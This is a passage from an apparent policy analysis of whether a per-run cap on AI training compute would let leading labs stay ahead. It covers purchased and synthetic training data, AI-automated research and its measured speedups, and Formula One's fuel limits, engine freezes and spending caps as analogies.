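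A cap that counted all training would eventually stop a model from learning this way, but not quickly. Updating a 100-billion-parameter model on five billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A thousand such updates, which would take seven months at Cursor's pace, would use 30% of a 10^25 FLOP cap.

### Data that a follower can buy

Labs also train models on records of work and examples written by experts, and in reinforcement-learning environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, where a model can take actions. Each task has a grader, usually a program that checks the result.

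Private data and user feedback can enter training in several ways. Experts write example answers for the AI to imitate, or scoring guides for the grader to apply. A lab can also save the steps its agents took and use them to train the next model. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that labs use such logs in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. An incumbent whose agents have done more work has more of these logs.

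Much of this material is for sale. The prices below for tasks and for copies of websites and products come from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build environments. The prices for records of work are Chinese prices from Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), converted at seven yuan to the dollar. The hourly rate is from *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*; Mercor hires experts to produce training data.

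| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Record of a user's actions in an app | $140 to $430 |
| Complete record of a piece of office work | About $1,400 |
| An hour of an expert's time | Up to $200 |
| One reinforcement-learning task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |

Suppose a developer sets aside 3 × 10^24 FLOP of its allowance for reinforcement learning on a model with 100 billion parameters. With Mechanize's figures of 64 attempts per task and 500,000 tokens per attempt, each task takes about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, including the training on those attempts. This is enough compute for almost 120,000 tasks, which would cost between $23 million and $230 million. The computing for the entire run at the cap costs only about $22 million, so a follower could afford a full-sized run but not the best tasks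 for it.

A lab wouldn't have to buy every task, though. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks taken from the public code site GitHub. A lab can also reuse its tasks for later models.

Incumbents can pay for exclusive use of the training tasks they buy. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a shared one. This is an expensive way to stay ahead, because a follower can commission similar tasks without exclusivity. If 10,000 tasks cost the follower $10 million, the incumbent pays $40 million to $50 million for exclusive use of the same number. But the follower has to know which tasks are worth having, and labs have been building more of their environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

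Followers already buy from the leaders' suppliers. The six largest Chinese labs spend roughly $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies, according to a Forbes report relayed by the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs in the business, who based it on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the figure covers data services in general and that nobody has given a separate figure for environments. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that the US government could stop these sales under existing law. That would make it harder for Chinese followers to catch up, but American followers could still buy from these companies.

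It's harder to establish how much the purchased data helps. Kourabi and Patel believe that access to these environments greatly improved the Chinese models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but that is a judgment about two models, not a controlled comparison. Quality also varies a great deal. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding tasks, and that 59.4% of 138 tasks checked had serious flaws. Labs have begun testing how much each purchase improves a model and blacklisting suppliers of poor data. Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks.

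### Synthetic data from strong models

A strong model can write training examples far more cheaply than experts can. For code, a lab can start with a working program and have a model introduce a bug. If one of the program's tests then fails, the lab has a new task and can use that test to grade attempted fixes. Kourabi and Patel describe this method and another that looks for bugs programmers fixed in the past. The second method produced 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 proposed code changes.

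Cursor's *Composer 2.5* explains why a lab might need many such tasks. During reinforcement learning, the model learned to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor had to find or create harder ones. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. Cursor also introduced a new way of giving the model feedback on individual steps, so we can't attribute the improvement in Composer 2.5 to synthetic data alone.

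An incumbent with a strong unreleased model could use it to write and check tasks that weaker models can't solve. Followers couldn't use that model, though they could distill a released one. But in coding, a follower can check synthetic tasks without a better model, because anybody can run a program's tests. The unreleased model would probably give a larger advantage in subjects such as law or design, where someone has to judge whether an answer is good. Patel and Han call for more research on how well synthetic data works, including whether a lab with a little excellent text should expand it synthetically or just train on it repeatedly.

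### A product company builds a competitive model

Kourabi and Patel say user data let Cursor and Windsurf, another maker of AI coding tools, train competitive models without a leading lab's resources. The clearest case is Cursor's Composer 2.5, which ranked third on an index of coding agents from the independent tester Artificial Analysis and second on cost per task, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

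Cursor started with the open weights of Kimi K2.5, pretrained the model further on a large amount of code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated versions of its own editor. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes the same approach for Composer in general, with specialization around real usage coming last. It's therefore unclear how much of Composer 2.5's success came from user data. The gains of 2% to 3% from live feedback on Composer 1.5 suggest that the open base model and the simulated tasks contributed much more. A company with many users and no frontier model of its own could still enter the market this way if someone else released a good base model. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP on the total compute in any one model, the roughly 5.8 × 10^24 spent on Kimi K2.5 would have left Cursor with about 4.2 × 10^24 for its own training.

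### When the feedback loop protects a leader

The case for a growing data advantage is that users bring data, data improves the model, and the better model brings more users. *Is knowledge power?*, by Hagiu and Wright, accepts that this loop exists but argues that it often fails to protect a company. Protection is strong only if the data adds a lot of value, keeps adding it as usage grows, stays relevant, and has few substitutes, and if the resulting improvements are hard to copy. Their companion article, *Data-enabled learning*, adds that these effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, such as those that make a phone network more useful as more people join.

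Returns to data diminish quickly in some products. A smart thermostat, for example, soon learns when its owner likes the heating on. But improving a self-driving car from 99% to 99.99% accuracy may determine whether anyone can use it. For AI models, more data probably helps little with common requests but remains valuable for long tasks, in which one rare mistake can ruin hours of work. If a certain mistake occurs once in a million sessions, a company with ten million sessions a day sees it ten times a day, while one with 100,000 sees it once every ten days. The larger company will find and fix such mistakes sooner, and it will keep this advantage for as long as rare mistakes matter to customers.

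Learning from one user gives a company an advantage with new customers only if it improves the product for other users. If a model remembers how one customer likes reports written, that customer has a reason to stay, but the memory does nothing to attract new ones. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) includes both kinds of learning in a model of competing firms. Cursor's feedback training improves the product for other users, since everyone gets the updated model.

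Old data is less valuable when models need fresh feedback. A leader with three years of user reactions can't rely on them if its newest model makes different mistakes, and the number of people using its product now is what matters. Hagiu and Wright also point out that a company with less data but more to learn gains more from each new customer, so it can afford to charge less. An entrant with a better algorithm can therefore win even if it starts with less data.

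An incumbent's huge archive may also contain the wrong kind of data. Hagiu and Wright give the example of x.ai, a startup whose AI assistant arranged meetings by email. Its founder said that Google had no useful data for this despite all its calendars and email, because none of it showed people negotiating with a software agent. Chat logs may be similarly unhelpful for training an agent that works for hours without a user. But Google may be better placed now. Kourabi and Patel note that it can see how hundreds of millions of people use its products, such as Docs and Sheets.

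Privacy limits what incumbents can learn from their most valuable customers. A Lawfare article warns companies that an AI lab could learn their business from their prompts and files and then compete with them. Companies that take this seriously will refuse to let labs train on their data. Mercor's business depends on that reluctance, because it hires former employees of such companies, who know how the work is done. It pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, or roughly $550 million a year. A follower could hire from the same pool, though few could spend that much.

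Financial News' *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (2026) reports that AI companies are buying workplace chats, emails and meeting materials from other firms. Huxiu describes how the founder of a profitable app asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice, and the friend said to stop making products and sell data instead. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) emphasizes that data is nonrival, meaning that one buyer's use of it doesn't use it up. A seller can therefore offer the same records to both a leading lab and a follower.

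Governments may also provide substitutes. China's National Data Administration published a plan in June 2026 to create high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields, according to Forward Future. Diane Staheli told a commission of the US Congress that American organizations may hold more or better data in total but find it harder to combine because of regulation, liability and commercial rivalry (*Diane Staheli Testimony*, 2026). Shared datasets would help Chinese followers most in fields where no single company has enough data of its own.

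If the feedback loop were very strong, new labs would struggle to win over users. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that China's best model was about eight months behind the American frontier. Less than three months later, Arena.ai ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 first in six of seven key categories, ahead of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *China’s ‘open source’ AI isn’t a gift — it’s a Trojan horse*. Arena.ai ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers, so years of user feedback should have helped the incumbents. However, if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, as US agencies allege, it may have benefited indirectly from Anthropic's user feedback.

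## AI systems that do the algorithmic research

A good model can help its developer build a better one indirectly, by attracting users, and directly, by doing research. If it finds a more efficient training method, the developer can train a better model with the same number of operations, and that model can do more research. A per-run cap doesn't stop this loop, because it doesn't limit how many copies of a finished model a developer runs.

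### Research input that grows with efficiency

In the law of idea production, efficiency grows at the rate θ × R^λ × A^(−β), and in the earlier examples research input, R, depended only on a developer's budget. Suppose instead that AI does all the research, and that R equals the developer's chip fleet, F, times A. Doubling efficiency then has the same effect on research as doubling the fleet. Putting F × A in place of R gives

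growth rate of A = θ × F^λ × A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates even if the developer never buys another chip. If r is below 1, the AI researchers improve more slowly than ideas get harder to find, so growth still slows, but less than it would without automation. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows by the same percentage every year.

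The loop also makes a larger fleet more valuable. If the leader has k times the follower's fleet, they share nothing, and r is below 1, the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's approaches

k^(r/(1−r))

Without automation it approaches k^r. The table uses k = 3.5 and assumes, as before, that this makes the leader's research 1.9 times as fast and that the leader's efficiency triples in the first year.

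| r | Long-run ratio without automation | Long-run ratio with automation | Ratio after ten years with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 150 | 14 |
| 1 | 3.5 | No limit | About 180 |

The loop makes little difference when r is low and an enormous difference as r approaches 1, though the largest ratios would take many decades to develop. With or without the loop, the follower needs 1.9 times as long as the leader to reach any given level, but with it, each year of delay corresponds to a larger gap between them.

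With an r of 2, the formula gives the leader infinite efficiency after about four years and the follower after almost eight. Infinite efficiency is impossible, so some limit on efficiency, or a shortage of something the equation leaves out, would stop the leader's gains before then. But the follower might be years behind at that point.

Setting R to F × A also assumes that better AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, which is generous. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If A raises only the labor part, r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, before progress accelerates on its own. With an r of 1, the long-run ratio would then be about 16 instead of growing without limit. Since a reasonable guess for r is around 1, with 0.5 and 2 both defensible, the weight on experiments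 could easily determine whether progress accelerates on its own.

### Code, experiments and agents

AI already does a large amount of work inside the leading labs. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people.

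OpenAI was also running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But its researchers had far more compute, so better agents explain only part of the increase. People still made most of the important choices. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

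Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure is still informative. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

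Some tests measure the quality of the work more directly. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. According to Tom's Hardware, the speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomized trial of a similar task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script with help from either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

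Both tests reward faster code, which saves time and money but doesn't improve a model trained at the cap. They also have a clear score, which makes them easier for an AI agent than deciding which idea is worth a large experiment.

OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to increase as fast as the amount of code it produces or the number of experiments it runs. As agents take over some tasks, researchers spend more of their time on the tasks agents do badly, and those tasks increasingly limit how fast research moves.

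### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether models themselves are improving faster comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

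METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

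METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic's own view was close to METR's, though its public wording gave a different impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report the company wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

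A doubled pace of improvement implies a much larger speedup in researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency (A) times physical compute (C). Suppose A and C each used to triple every year, so that effective compute grew ninefold. Doubling that pace means growing 81-fold a year. If C still only triples, A has to grow 27-fold, which is three times its old pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labor and experiments matter equally and only labor has sped up, the researchers' speedup must be the square of the speedup in A, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold because ideas are getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

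By the same arithmetic, if a cap stopped C from growing and A kept growing 27-fold a year, Anthropic would still improve roughly one and a half times as fast as it did before October 2025, when its training runs were getting larger. That is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that better methods caused the whole acceleration and that researchers could keep finding them without ever larger runs to test them in.

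### Other explanations for the acceleration

The speedup at Anthropic could have a simpler cause. As nostalgebraist suggested, the company may just have begun large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI. OpenAI's own progress sped up well before coding agents could do much research. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst argues more generally that labs have been scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point, which produces fast gains only for a while.

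One of METR's own results fits this explanation. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4, as one would expect if the other developers had sped up earlier. METR instead suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued.

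Unreleased models provide some evidence that the change was more than a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a jump when Mythos arrived, with no other change in the rate. When METR added internal models, the trend stayed steep after the jump. But the statistical case isn't strong. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits quite well. dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

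Part of the speedup could also have come from more compute for experiments. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but this does not rule out growth in experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's model, progress doubles if AI doubles the labor and the company doubles experiment compute, but AI labor accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli puts AI's actual share below half.

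These explanations have different consequences for a lead. If each lab gets a single large boost when it adopts reinforcement learning, late adopters catch up and the effect on the ratio disappears. If extra experiment compute caused much of the speedup, a developer with few chips couldn't match it just by using the same AI agents. If AI labor was the main cause, the effect on a follower depends on how good a model it can use.

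### Davidson's three links

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the loop into three stages. A more capable model supplies more research labor, more labor produces more total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. He asks how much METR's findings should change our estimate of each stage's strength.

He revised the first stage upward the most. A moderate rise in capability recently brought a large rise in useful AI labor, larger than he had expected.

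The middle stage depends on how well extra labor can make up for a shortage of experiments. Some economists hold that if labor grows faster while compute doesn't, compute holds progress back almost completely. Davidson thinks a roughly twofold speedup, obtained mostly from extra labor, rules out such strong bottlenecks, but it doesn't rule out ones that become serious a little later, which he always considered more plausible. The twofold figure comes from a company whose training runs were still growing. Davidson notes that if many improvements work only at new scales, progress could be much slower once runs stop getting larger. METR foresaw no bottleneck over the next year, which he counts as some evidence against this, though it was assessing a company without a cap.

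Tadepalli's argument weakens Davidson's conclusion about this stage, because Davidson assumes that compute growth did not accelerate. If Anthropic shifted more chips to experiments as its researchers sped up, the twofold gain is weaker evidence of what labor can do alone.

The last stage corresponds to r. Some recent progress seems to have come from easier discoveries, such as those in reinforcement learning, so research effort has produced slightly more progress than he thought. Anyone who doubts that AI labor caused the speedup has reason to revise this stage more, since something else must explain the faster progress.

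Overall he sees a strong case that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only a moderate case that progress will then keep accelerating. Even without that acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, whose work supplied several of the estimates of r above, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, puts it above 50%.

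### Three followers with different access

A follower doesn't have to use its own model for research. If it can use the leader's latest model at once, and run it on its own chips or rent it at cost, its research input becomes its own fleet times the leader's A. The two developers then differ only in the number of chips, and the long-run ratio is

k^r

That is the same as without automation, even when r is above 1, because whatever speeds up the leader's AI researchers also speeds up the follower's.

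The next table compares a follower that has immediate access to the leader's model, one that gets each version six months late, and one that has only its own models. Each has a fleet 3.5 times smaller than the leader's, starts level with the leader, and has to find every improvement itself. The follower with delayed access uses its own model whenever it is better than the one it can rent.

| Follower's access | Ratio after five years, r = 0.5 | Long-run ratio, r = 0.5 | Ratio after five years, r = 1 | Long-run ratio, r = 1 |
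|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Six months late | 2.0 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| None | 2.5 | 3.5 | 13 | No limit |

Having some access to the leader's model matters far more than having it immediately. With an r of 0.5, a six-month delay hardly matters in the long run, because the leader improves less and less every six months. With an r of 1, the leader's efficiency keeps tripling every year, so the rented model is always 1.7 times less efficient than the leader's, and the long-run ratio is 1.7 times larger.

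The current delay for paying customers may be quite short. dprkay compared two of Anthropic's internal models with public models of the same date and found the internal ones 1.6 to 1.7 index points better. At the recent rate of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. But the internal and public models may be versions of the same underlying models, and the gap could be larger at other times. The best open-weight models lag by about three months, but a follower can run them without anyone's permission. The available models are also getting more useful for research, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

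METR's trial with the fine-tuning script gives some idea of how much using an older model slows a lab's research. If Fable 5 made all research labor 1.8 times as productive as Opus 4.6 did, then under Greenblatt's model a lab with Fable 5 would do research about 1.4 times as fast as a lab with Opus 4.6 and the same chips for experiments. One coding task can't establish that Fable 5 has this effect on all research labor, and its advantage could be larger or smaller in work that requires judgment.

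A leader can also end rivals' access to its models, either by keeping its best models for its own researchers or by refusing to serve rivals. It would lose revenue, but if r were close to 1, a growing research lead might be worth more than that revenue. If a follower were in another country, its access would also depend on relations between the two governments.

### The price of running the agents

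Even a follower with full access to the model may not be able to afford to use it as much as a leading lab does. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is about $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for each researcher in the top tenth. A follower with 100 researchers could give them all the median level of use for about $15 million a year. Giving them all the top-tenth level would cost about $175 million, more than MiniMax spent on all its research and development compute in the year to late 2025.

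OpenAI doesn't pay public prices for its own models. dprkay supposes the true cost might be a tenth of the list price, in which case the leader could do for $17.5 million what costs the follower $175 million. Running an open-weight model would avoid the markup, but the follower would have to divert chips from its experiments to run it.

Automation does help a follower that has money but can't hire enough experienced researchers, such as people who know how to debug a large training run. OpenAI's staff say agents are especially good at fixing problems with research infrastructure, and one team there stopped holding regular sessions to help researchers with their experiments because so few came. As AI takes over more of this work, the incumbents' advantage depends less on staff and more on chips.

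### Discoveries that others can copy

All three followers in the table find every improvement themselves, which makes the leader's position look stronger than it probably is. AI agents may spend a lot of compute on a discovery that takes very little compute to copy. Prime Intellect's agents needed about 10,000 trial runs to cut the NanoGPT record by 2%, but anyone can use the resulting code.

Agents should also make it faster to copy published methods. Implementing one and checking that it works is a well-defined task, the kind that OpenAI's automated intern can already do under supervision. Humans still mostly choose which new directions to pursue. Current agents may therefore help a follower that knows what to copy more than a leader that has to decide what to try next. This advantage would shrink if agents became as good at choosing directions as they are at implementing methods.

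Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could learn a lot from its research. It described its redactions to METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If automation speeds up the leader's research, a follower that takes just as long to copy its methods falls further behind. When the leader's efficiency triples every year, a four-month delay leaves the leader at most 1.4 times as efficient as the follower. If AI doubles the leader's pace, so that its efficiency grows ninefold a year, the same delay leaves it up to 2.1 times as efficient. To keep the ratio at 1.4, the follower would have to copy each method within two months.

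## What Formula One's engine freezes and spending caps show

AI developers have not yet competed under a cap on training runs, but Formula One teams have competed under similar limits, and their results are public. Over the past two decades, the sport's governing body has restricted how much fuel a car may burn, how far a manufacturer may change its engine, how much a team may spend and how many tests it may run.

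### How the competition works

Each team designs its own car and enters two in each of about 22 races a year. Drivers earn points for their finishing positions. The driver with the most points wins the drivers' championship, and the team with the most wins the constructors' championship. A team can build its own engine, as Mercedes and Ferrari do, or buy one from a rival. In 2026 five companies made engines for 11 teams. The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA) writes the rules and inspects the cars.

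Race results depend much more on the car than on the driver. *Bayesian Analysis of Formula One Race Results* (van Kesteren and Bergkamp, 2022) separated the two by comparing teammates, who have the same car, and by following drivers who changed teams. Over 160 races from 2014 to 2021, teams accounted for about 88% of the variation that the model attributed to teams and drivers. Championships are therefore a reasonable guide to engineering, but they exaggerate small differences, because a car that is a few tenths of a second a lap faster than the rest can win most of a season's races.

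### The same fuel for every car

The closest match to a per-run cap is the fuel limit of 2014. The FIA's *Formula One Power Unit Regulations 2014* allowed each car 100 kg of fuel per race and a flow of at most 100 kg an hour. At that rate the fuel releases heat at 1,240 kW, according to Autosport, so the power an engine can get from it is

power = thermal efficiency × 1,240 kW

Thermal efficiency is the share of the fuel's heat that the engine turns into useful work. The equation has the same form as E = A × C, with fuel flow in place of training compute. An engine with 44% efficiency produces about 546 kW, and one with 40% produces about 496 kW. The maker of the weaker engine can close the gap only by raising its efficiency.

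Honda explains that until 2013 engineers raised power mostly by feeding more air and fuel into the engine. The new limit made that impossible, so they turned to efficiency. *Mercedes F1 engine hits new benchmark on dyno* quotes the team's own figures of 29% peak efficiency for the old engines, 44% for its first engine under the new rules in 2014, and over 50% for a later version on a test bench in 2017. Part of the first jump came from looser rules, because the FIA allowed turbochargers again after banning them in 1989 and let teams turn exhaust heat into electricity.

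Mercedes also said that its 2005 engine needed 194 kg of fuel an hour to make the same power. Power per unit of fuel therefore rose 1.9-fold in 12 years, or about 6% a year. A common estimate of the comparable measure for AI training, compute-equivalent gain, is threefold a year.

Mercedes had the best engine from the start. Motor Sport Magazine attributes this to the time and resources Mercedes spent before 2014, while Ferrari was slower to commit fully. An AI lab that did more efficiency research before a cap took effect would have the same kind of head start. The Mercedes team won 51 of the 59 races from 2014 to 2016 and 60 of the 101 from 2017 to 2021, and it won the constructors' title in all eight seasons.

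Rivals caught up, but it took years. Honda returned to the sport in 2015 with a weak and unreliable engine. It won its first race of the new era in 2019, and in 2021 Max Verstappen won the drivers' title in a Honda-powered Red Bull. According to the reference site doc.surf, the 2021 engine made over 100 kW more than the 2015 one at the same fuel flow. If Autosport's figure is right, Mercedes gained 109 horsepower, or about 80 kW, from the same fuel between 2014 and 2017.

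Honda gained some of this power by mixing more air with the fuel, because a leaner mixture burns more efficiently. The FIA limited how tightly an engine could compress the mixture, but not how much air it could contain. Honda built a larger compressor to force more air in, and it borrowed technology from its business jets.

*Drivers of Success* (Lindner, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to qualifying times as well as race results and finds a similar pattern over the whole period. Mercedes began 2014 with a particularly strong car, Red Bull gradually improved, and Ferrari got worse in the middle years before stabilizing. The teams therefore did not converge at the same pace, even with equal fuel.

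Thermal efficiency also has a known ceiling. An engine that is 50% efficient can at most double its output from the same fuel, and practical limits are much tighter. Followers can catch up more easily because the leader is running out of improvements. AI training may still have room for a 1,000-fold gain or more, so a leading lab might not reach such a limit for a long time.

Even a simple fuel limit needed strict policing. Shortly before the 2014 season, the FIA told teams that its own sensor would be the main check on fuel flow, according to F1 Fanatic (2014). Red Bull distrusted the sensor and relied on its own calculations in the first race, and the stewards took away Daniel Ricciardo's second place. After the 2019 season, rivals alleged that Ferrari's engine had broken the rules. The FIA investigated and reached a confidential settlement with Ferrari. The team fell from second in 2019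 to sixth in 2020, which Van Kesteren and Bergkamp attribute to its weaker engine after the settlement. If a cap on training compute were as hard to enforce, an apparent lead in efficiency might come partly from uncounted compute.

### Freezing the engines

An engine freeze directly restricts improvement, so it resembles a ban on algorithmic research more than a cap on training runs. The FIA froze engine designs from 2007 to 2013 and again from 2022 to 2025, and limited changes in between.

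| Seasons | Engine rules | Constructors' champion | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | Frozen | Ferrari | Ferrari |
| 2009 | Frozen | Brawn | Mercedes |
| 2010–2013 | Frozen | Red Bull | Renault |
| 2014–2016 | New design, rationed changes | Mercedes | Mercedes |
| 2017–2021 | Freer development | Mercedes | Mercedes |
| 2022–2023 | Frozen | Red Bull | Honda design |
| 2024–2025 | Frozen | McLaren | Mercedes |
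| 2026 | New design, extra help for weak makers | Mercedes | Mercedes |

The first freeze did not lock in one champion. The engines were a mature design and fairly equal, so teams competed on other parts of the car. The FIA also let manufacturers fix reliability problems, and when Renault had fallen behind by the end of 2008, the FIA let it make extra changes for the next season. Red Bull then won four titles in a row with Renault engines, from 2010 to 2013, largely through better aerodynamics.

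The FIA expected a freeze to be riskier with a new technology. In the FIA's 2014 guide, its official Fabrice Lom warned that a manufacturer with a superior first design could dominate throughout the freeze. The FIA chose a gradual schedule instead. It assigned each part of the engine one to three tokens, 66 in total, and a manufacturer had to spend a part's tokens to change it. Each manufacturer could spend 32 tokens for 2015, and the allowance was due to shrink to 15 by 2018. According to F1i's *How does the 2015 engine unfreeze work?*, changing the turbine took two tokens and changing the oil pump took one.

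Every manufacturer got the same number of tokens, but Renault and Honda had weak engines that needed more changes than Mercedes' strong one. The manufacturers behind Mercedes relied on exceptions. The 2015 rules left out a deadline for submitting final designs, and F1i's *Sporting some changes* reports that the FIA therefore had to let manufacturers spend tokens throughout the season. According to Pitpass' *Honda free to develop PU in 2015*, Ferrari and Renault used this loophole, and the FIA gave Honda an allowance after it complained. Honda got nine tokens, the average its rivals had left.

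The FIA later raised the 2016 allowance and abolished tokens from 2017. Its statement in Formula 1's *FIA confirms revised engine regulations for 2017* (2016) lists this among measures to bring engine performance closer together. The FIA had evidently concluded that the tokens were hurting the followers. Mercedes won a smaller share of races after the tokens ended, but the FIA also introduced wider cars and tires in 2017, so we can't credit the engine rules alone.

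The freeze from 2022 was harder on the weakest manufacturer, Renault. Red Bull wanted the freeze because Honda was leaving the sport, and it hoped to keep using Honda's engines without paying to develop them. The rules again allowed reliability fixes, and Renault said it had designed its 2022 engine for power first because it could repair faults later, but it still ended up behind. In July 2023 the FIA told teams there was a notable gap between the engines, but the manufacturers never agreed on extra changes for Renault. In 2024 Renault announced that it would stop making Formula One engines after 2025, partly to save money, and its team now buys engines from Mercedes.

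The title still changed hands during this freeze, because a team could buy a strong engine. According to Formula 1's *F1 engine customers to get same-year power units from 2016*, the rules have required manufacturers since 2016 to supply customers with the same engine their own team uses. McLaren won in 2024 with a Mercedes engine, while the Mercedes team came fourth. An AI follower with immediate access to the leader's best model would be in a somewhat similar position, since it would no longer need to match the leader at everything.

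### A cap on spending

In 2021 the FIA limited what each team could spend on its car. *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?* (Barretto, 2026) gives the amounts below, before adjustments for inflation and extra races. The FIA added a separate cap for engine makers in 2023.

| Season | Cap for each team | Cap for each engine maker |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $145 million | None |
| 2022 | $140 million | None |
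| 2023–2025 | $135 million | $95 million |
| 2026 | $215 million | $190 million |

The teams' cap rises sharply in 2026 mostly because it covers more kinds of spending. It now includes depreciation on factories and equipment, and the full cost of employees who spend only part of their time on Formula One. It still excludes drivers' pay and the salaries of the three best-paid staff, so a rich team can outbid others for a star designer.

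This cap covers research as well as the finished car, so it is much broader than a cap on each training run. Under a per-run cap, a leading AI lab could still spend 50 times as much on experiments as a follower. Two racing teams that spend up to the cost cap have almost the same budget, apart from the exempt items. But teams that were rich before 2021 kept the factories and knowledge they had paid for. In a discussion published by GPFans, the journalist Sam Hall said this gave them a higher starting point, and he expected the gaps to shrink gradually.

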